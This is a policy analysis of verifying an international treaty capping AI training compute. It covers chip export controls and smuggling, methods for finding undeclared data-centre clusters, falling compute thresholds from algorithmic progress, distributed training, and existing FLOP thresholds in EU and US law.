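The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a tracking method. It could choose among several, including audits at the customer's site, and would not have to require pings. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the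 Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which might give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the worry is reasonable. One order in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, for 2,400 chips, was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's own staff.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which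 can report the chips' location for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would still work if an owner tried to fake a chip's location.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Match Act would have the United States negotiate with its allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on their companies anyway. Negotiators softened one clause so that ASML would need American permission to service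 restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from servicing them.

If the Chip Security Act passes, it will lead to much of the technology needed for a treaty's chip register. But the Act applies only to chips that go abroad, and a register limited to those chips would omit most of the world's AI computing power, which is in the United States.

### China turns down the H200

The United States also relaxed some of its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that followed in January. BIS would consider each application separately, independent testers in the United States would examine the chips, and exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American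 customers. The United States also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The Chinese government then restricted the imports. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the government had not approved large-scale imports. Those waiting chips have nearly as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, on Epoch's central estimate. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

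China refused the chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies wanted them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales by arguing that the controls helped Chinese competitors. He had an obvious interest in that argument, but China's refusal gives it some support. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls cannot have created its desire for independence. They probably strengthened it, because the United States changed what China could buy in 2022, 2023 and twice in 2025, which gave China good reason to look for other suppliers.

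China has not yet found a substitute that comes close to replacing Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch's figures for memory supply imply an even lower share in 2026, though Huawei may still be using stockpiled imported memory. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment have therefore held China back more effectively than the controls on finished chips, presumably because chips are much easier to smuggle than factories. But a government that accepts such a shortage to become independent is also likely to keep investing until it succeeds.

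### If China were a signatory

The smuggling record is a reasonable guide to what might happen between a treaty's members and a large state outside it. Smuggling would probably be less of a problem under a treaty that China had joined. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a smuggler risks arrest only until the goods arrive. A Chinese government that wanted the treaty to work could prosecute sellers, search their warehouses and question their customers. If the government only pretended to cooperate, the treaty would work less well than the controls do now, because other members would be selling China chips legally.

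Chips already smuggled into China would be a problem from the start. China would have to declare all its clusters, including hundreds of thousands of chips that are there in violation of American law. The chips' owners would be unlikely to come forward if they could face American sanctions or lose their hardware, so the United States would probably have to offer an amnesty.

The H200 episode also suggests that access to chips may be a weak incentive for China to join a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, one reward for joining is the right to buy chips from other members, but China has just left 600,000 chips in a warehouse. It might value the offer more if the treaty guaranteed supply for many years. The United States would then have to give up a control it uses to stay ahead, and it has kept export controls out of its 2026 talks with China on AI.

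## Finding clusters nobody has declared

A chip register covers only the chips that owners declare or inspectors have tracked, and owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to declare them. Somebody would have to search for the unregistered clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think this search would be the first part of an agreement to fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement must control all hardware powerful enough to be used to break it. Governments would therefore have to prevent forbidden work at monitored sites, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about the first two tasks because inspectors can always fall back on cutting a site's power or halting a factory's production. Inspectors have no such fallback for hidden clusters,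 because they cannot shut down machines they have not found.

Monitoring and tracking also depend little on a cluster's size, because inspectors can follow chips one by one. But searching for undeclared clusters gets harder as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, because the buildings inspectors must find become smaller, more numerous and more ordinary. Secret chip factories would also become easier to build, but they would still be bigger than the clusters inspectors were looking for by then, so the search for clusters would fail first.

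If governments track every new chip, they need to find existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock cannot grow, and it shrinks as chips wear out.

### What the existing proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals into 34 kinds and recorded which proposals contain each kind. The table gives the totals for the four proposals that set a training cap.

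| Proposal | Preventing escape from monitored sites (of 15) | Preventing untracked purchases (of 11) | Detecting hidden capacity (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and others | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The other four are verification studies that set no cap, and each includes at least four of the eight ways to detect hidden chips.

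Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on monitored sites and pay less attention to purchases and detection. Their tables support this only in part. On average, a proposal contains 47 per cent of the listed measures for monitored sites, 39 per cent for purchases and 47 per cent for detection. The plans that neglect detection are mostly two of those that set a cap. Aguirre's plan would allow clusters of up to about 100,000 H100s, so it has less need to find small ones, but by this count it also has no measure for finding larger ones. The plan by Al Ramiah and others includes challenge inspections, which Koopmanschap and Barten list under monitored sites, although inspectors could also use them to visit an undeclared building.

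### Counting the missing chips

Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to particular companies. The remaining 4.5 million include about 1.1 million that went to Chinese buyers Epoch does not list separately and nearly 3.4 million that went to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since a cluster of that size would nearly match Colossus 2, the most powerful site in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

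Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also does not record where chips are or who uses them. Its total for China leaves out smuggled chips, which must therefore be counted elsewhere in the world total, some perhaps still under the name of a company that bought them legally and resold them.

When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had linked only 15 per cent of the world's chips to an identified facility. That figure came from an early version of the database that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced that November. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the coverage at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 30 and 79 per cent. A research group working mainly from public sources roughly tripled its coverage in about a year. This suggests that many of the missing chips were in places where nobody had yet looked, though the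 construction of huge new sites, which are easy to find, probably also helped.

This success would be harder to repeat in a closed country. Epoch AI often needs a lead from a company, the press, social media or another database before it knows where to look. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched pictures of Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Local governments in the United States often publish permits online, including air-quality permits that list a site's backup generators. Most sites in the database are American. So even if an agreement set identical rules for both countries, China could learn more about American clusters from public sources than the United States could learn about Chinese ones.

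### What satellites can see

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. Removing the heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are seldom economic for loads below 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of big towers beside such a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

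A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with the type of air-conditioning unit that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. A hundred H100s running at half their rated speed would need about eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the main training cap proposed by Scher and colleagues.

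The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. No site in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test does not show where in that range the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings it examined.

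The detection limit is a level of power and heat, so more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built three years later would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. An agreement that controlled all new chips would stop this from getting worse, but the longer governments took to conclude one, the more computing a barely visible site could hold.

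### Records and people

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary in pictures. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays fairly flat, as does that of smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, so inspectors could not assume that a large, steady load came from an AI cluster.

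They could, however, list places to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. The same study puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. If a team of inspectors could visit 100 sites a year, 14 teams could visit the high estimate of 1,325 large sites within a year, but the smaller ones might take 300 teams. Those teams would still see only buildings already labelled as data centres, and a load of 0.1 megawatts is common among millions of other commercial customers.

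For smaller sites, a search would have to rely more on documents and informants. Investigators can trace chip sales to buyers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres also need many specialised components whose suppliers keep records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, which might reveal unexplained payments for renting chips or hiring researchers. It suggests that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research and then investigate them. Agencies could also run sting operations, in which an officer pretends to represent a secret project and sees who offers to join it or supply chips.

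*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2004 British inquiry in its comparison with secret weapons programmes. The precedent is mixed, because intelligence agencies had helped to uncover Libya's nuclear programme but had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. The paper still rates human sources as highly feasible and available within a year, since they need no new technology.

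Whistleblowers could report a cluster of any size, although a small site has fewer people who might do so. If *n* people know about a forbidden project and each has a probability *r* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is 1 per cent, 500 people would give a 99 per cent chance of a report within a year, 50 people about 39 per cent and ten people just under 10 per cent. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same police force. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure, anonymous reporting channels, which would help most in states where fear keeps *r* low.

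### Whose consent each method needs

How well these methods would work in a country depends heavily on its government. Koopmanschap and Barten state the requirements for using satellites, aircraft and electricity records, and the requirements for the other methods follow from who holds the information.

| Method | What it adds | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A first search for large sites | Nobody's |
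| Aircraft and drones | Closer pictures, taken from more angles | The host state's, to use its airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The host's utilities' |
| Chip sales records | The names of buyers | The seller's state's |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Plans and the people involved | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | Knowledge from inside a project | Nobody's to receive a report, but the host's to protect the person at home |
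| Official interviews | Inconsistencies between researchers' accounts | The host's |
| Challenge inspections | Confirmation of what a building contains | The host's, usually given in advance by treaty |

Whether a state has signed the agreement matters more for finding undeclared clusters than for any other part of enforcement. A signatory would hand over its utilities' records and let inspectors question its researchers and enter a suspected site. Scher and colleagues observe that anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is, so a single visit could settle a suspicion raised by satellite pictures. Members would have only satellites, spies, defectors and the records of companies on their own territory to find clusters in a state outside the agreement.

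Those methods should find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more outside the coalition, but often could not show what a cluster was for. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI cluster can draw the same power for years. If a non-member state refused inspection, the coalition would have to act on a suspicion it could easily have checked in a member state, or do nothing.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely largely on satellites and spies, as it would with a country outside the agreement. An exemption for military bases would have the same effect in every country, because inspectors could see a suspicious cooling plant from above but could not visit it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would give international bodies the power to search homes, files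 and computers, since national police might be lax with their own country's projects and foreign police might abuse their access.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects the United States and China to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips by finding the large data centres and following customer records for the rest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those its companies rent abroad. If China hid 1.5 per cent of that, it would have about 42,000 hidden H100-equivalents.

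Whether this would matter depends on how large a training run governments feared. At half their rated speed, 42,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so it can accept leaving those chips unfound. If Scher and colleagues are right that a run above their cap might be dangerous, they could not accept that.

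How much hidden computing to tolerate is a political question that no instrument can settle. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares it with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which governments will limit inspections for fear of spying, the limits will leave doubts, and opponents of an agreement will cite those doubts to demand more inspections.

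Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents has little support. It rests on one openly published analysis, which shows that outsiders can find sites of that size but not that they would miss all smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find considerably smaller sites with methods they do not publish. Deliberate concealment, however, might hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

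They also don't cover who would respond to a detection, or how. The response matters because a search may take months, while an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft in 2.3 days. Inspectors would therefore probably arrive after the violation. They could still seize the chips, but copies of the model might already be elsewhere. Daley says that a system which detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". If the dangerous run required 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however, the same cluster would need more than three years, so governments would still have time to stop it after a search of several months.

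## Training on less compute or across many sites

Hidden clusters are harder to find if a dangerous model needs fewer chips, or if its developer can spread the chips over many places. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, and a cap on that run does not restrict this later work. Together these trends are the strongest technical objection to controlling AI through compute.

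### How fast the required compute falls

Suppose the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years,

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

At the threefold rate that MIRI cites, the compute needed to train a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP within five years, or in under three at a sixfold rate. Published estimates of *g* differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

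The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well language models predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: five to 14 months). The estimate covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out any gains from later stages.

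Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they estimated how much extra compute alone raises capability, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Their central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, but the range across the three families runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. They also estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for recent leading models. On those figures, freezing the size of training runs would slow progress by a little less than half.

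The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement. It estimates how much less compute developers need each year to match a capability that someone has already reached. For each of several scores on an index of tests, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The lines give a yearly saving of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averages them. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. As a check, he compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute.

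Readers objected that the method was unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports savings ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, and developers may have tuned newer models to do well on these tests. But the commenter who made these objections most forcefully still forecast a saving of about thirteenfold over the following year for one score.

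Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the estimates and settles on tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, cites a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold saving inferred from the prices of open models.

The table shows how long it would take for a model to fall under MIRI's thresholds according to each of the four main estimates. The last column starts from the largest training runs of late 2025.

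| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly saving | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Years from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after pretraining | 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Informal judgement about all stages of training | 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability already reached | 20-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 |

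The figure a treaty should plan for depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Catching up is fast partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason. Epoch AI points out that distillation reproduces an existing capability with less compute but does not lead to new ones. If all frontier training stopped, rapid catch-up could let small clusters match today's best models, but it would not by itself produce superintelligence. A government worried that amateurs might use AI to design pathogens should therefore plan for roughly the twentyfold figure. One worried mainly about superintelligence has more reason to use the lower estimates.

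### Would a cap slow the savings too?

All these estimates come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and the savings might be smaller if the runs stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly saving would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Much of the gain may have come from better training data, including text generated by other models. Some may have come from improvements that help large runs much more than small ones.

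*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests the second explanation by training small models of two designs, the modern transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM to reach the same result in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth as much in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, the total saving would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, and most of the rest from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

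This is probably the best reply to the argument about falling thresholds. If developers became more efficient largely by applying a few old ideas in ever bigger runs, a cap on the size of runs would also slow further gains in efficiency. A run of 10²² FLOP would then become dangerous later than the simple calculation above implies.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that data mattered more. Even if the paper is right, a treaty might work only until someone found the next major design change.

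### Capability added after pretraining

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks. They can also let the finished model use more compute on each question, for example to reason at length or make many attempts. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that greater use of these methods could profoundly change how governments regulate AI, and develops the argument in a later report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

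Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times the compute to answer a question can improve the answer as much as using three to ten times the compute in pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) uses 10,000 times the usual compute on a task and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap. Current methods often stop helping after two or three such tenfold increases, but developers are finding ways to go further. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute to answer a question as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

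A cap that counted only pretraining would miss a large part of training. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. The MIRI draft partly covers this by separately limiting post-training to 10²³ FLOP. But that limit might still allow large gains. By one estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as models with ten times their training compute.

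Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the compute that a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that the usual estimates leave it out. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from but took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. If a treaty counted only the compute used to train the smaller model, a developer could run most of the computation on chips that it had declared for inference.

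Ord describes a more powerful version of this method. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by using extra compute to search for better moves than it would have chosen unaided. The developers trained the model to choose those moves without the search, then repeated the process. Within 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord doesn't know whether the method would work as well for language models, and thinks the lack of a public success is a reason for doubt. If the method did work as well, inspectors could no longer treat inference as harmless, because developers would use a model's answers to train its successor.

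The exemption for existing models leaves another gap, because their owners could get better results without further training by giving the models more compute on each task. That compute does not need to be at one large site, so Ord expects this approach to make monitoring the biggest data centres less useful.

Hardware would still limit how widely people could use such a method. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This would make it hard to automate a whole industry but would matter much less to someone who wanted help with a single weapon, so a register of chips would limit the first use better than the second.

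Large clusters still give developers an advantage, because the biggest models also benefit from extra compute on each task. Reinforcement learning can also be very inefficient. Ord says Grok 4 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP in post-training without seeming to improve much. He therefore thinks the most capable models will probably still need a great deal of compute, and that governments should adjust their thresholds rather than abandon them. That is a good reason to expect a cap to hold back the leading developers, but it doesn't show that the models they could build under the cap would be safe.

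He suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and setting a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of compute on each task. He also suggests testing what a model can do when it has a large compute budget. These tests would catch gains that a count of training FLOP would miss, but only once the model existed.

### Training over long distances

In ordinary training, each chip works on some of the data, calculates how to adjust the model and shares the result with the others. The chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. For a model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is about 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours, so nobody could train such a model this way over ordinary internet links.

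Sites can reduce the traffic between them by communicating less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, after which the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If they exchange changes every 50 steps instead of every step, the traffic falls to a fiftieth, and compressing the changes reduces it further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and generally wastes more as the number of copies grows.

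*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to use these methods. A large company could link several of its own data centres, or volunteers could pool their hardware over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates the company version with a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to linking distant ones. A treaty could easily cover such a run, because satellites could detect every site and inspectors could add up the computation done at all of them.

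Volunteers are harder to regulate because no single owner can shut down all the hardware. The largest published volunteer run that used infrequent exchanges produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during the run, and the finished model did about as well on standard tests as models of similar size trained in data centres.

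It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap and a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of late 2025. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's authorities would have had to approve and monitor the run, but it is unclear who would have applied for approval.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the compute used in such projects has been growing about twentyfold a year. It concludes that training a frontier model this way is technically feasible, but that the projects are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade. A rough calculation supports this. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year until 2024. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year, and a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close. If a treaty froze frontier compute and the projects kept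 growing at the same rate, closing the gap would take only a little over two years, but the projects would need far more chips, which a register is meant to stop them from acquiring.

A well-funded developer trying to avoid monitoring would not need volunteers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a MIRI paper based on a simulation, finds that developers could spread training runs above existing and proposed compute thresholds over unregistered sites, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The result is less certain for the largest runs, because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models and fewer sites. It also assumes that the developer can find enough good training data.

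### A limit on memory

The original MIRI draft banned linking small clusters for a forbidden run. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule would be hard to enforce, because an owner whose small cluster was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger. In April 2026 MIRI therefore broadened its definition of a cluster that owners must declare. The definition had covered clusters faster than 16 H100s, and it now also covers those with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

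Memory matters because each site usually has to hold a whole copy of the model, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the new limit, an undeclared site can hold only a smaller model, which uses a very large amount of training less efficiently. A developer could instead split each copy across several sites, but they would have to communicate more and would lose efficiency. Rahman expects the rule to impose little burden on others, since an ordinary research workstation with four to eight processors is well below the limit.

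MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. Rahman gives the same figure for the sites but estimates that the cost rises by about 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a doubling would not deter a government that badly wanted the model. The increase in sites is more useful, because each site needs premises, equipment and maintenance staff, any of which might reveal the project.

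### How much time each reply would buy

The replies can be compared by how long they would delay the day when a forbidden capability comes within reach. A measure that cuts the available compute by a factor *F* buys

years = ln *F* ÷ ln *g*

The table applies this to three rates of progress.

| Reply | Years bought at 3-fold | At 6-fold | At 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the training cap tenfold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
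| Finding nine-tenths of a cheat's chips | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| A memory limit that doubles the cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Research restrictions, for a hundredfold saving | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

The simplest response is to lower the cap, but regulators can't keep doing this for long. A single H100 at half its rated speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about eight months, so a cap much below that would apply to anyone with one good chip. The years in the first two rows also should not be added together, because a cap restrains only people who obey it, while a register restrains those who don't.

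Chip tracking is especially useful against distributed training, because spreading a run over many sites wastes compute and so takes more chips. Rahman favours a register combined with checks on each chip's location. But many existing chips lack the features needed for these checks, and owners can't add them later. Developers can also combine different types of chip in one run, so old, unregistered hardware would remain useful to anyone evading the rules until it wore out.

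The figures for research restrictions rest on Rahman's assumption, made after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, that under their agreement algorithms would become 50 per cent more efficient each year instead of three times as efficient. At that rate, any given saving in compute would take 2.7 times as long to achieve. The table assumes that the restrictions would slow faster rates of progress in the same proportion. Nobody has tried to hold back a whole field of research like this, and a single important discovery that leaked could take several years off these figures.

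Whistleblowers limit how long a project can stay secret, although they do not slow algorithmic progress. If 250 people knew about a project and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 92 per cent. At a threefold annual saving, the same project might need only 28 people after two years, and the chance would fall to about 25 per cent. At a sixfold annual saving, it would fall to about 34 per cent after only one year. On these assumptions, a whistleblower programme might be a strong deterrent for a year or two and a weaker one afterwards.

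Rahman also rates how well the measures would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
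| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four and rejects the last two. None gets a high rating against a state. The rules would therefore be easier to enforce against a company or a group of volunteers than against a government, which can hide its purchases and frighten its staff. Challenge inspections would help least with the United States and China, because the MIRI draft lets either country block inspections of its own territory.

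The training cap also has some margin. If danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remain low enough for about six years, or 15 if the research restrictions slowed that progress as much as Rahman assumes. If the yearly cut is twentyfold, those periods shrink to about two years and just under six. All of them are shorter than the thirty years or more that Yudkowsky suggested it might take to learn to build superhuman AI safely.

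## What governments have accepted: thresholds in law and the US–China talks of 2026

A training cap delays nothing until governments adopt it. Governments already regulate AI by training compute, with FLOP thresholds written into law, but none of those thresholds stops anyone from training a model. The United States and China began talks on AI risks in 2026 but did not discuss a cap in public. The only pauses in training that year were by companies acting alone.

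### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to train a model.

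The two-week deadline for notice would be far too long for a cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its rated speed would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days, so a developer that planned a run and began it the same day could finish long before its notice was due. The delay matters less in a law about selling models, because the Commission can still keep the model off the market, but a cap would already have been broken by the time the notice was due.

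In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, also had to report its location and total computing power. This was the start of a national register, but its threshold was more than 6,000 times as high as the one in the MIRI draft. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

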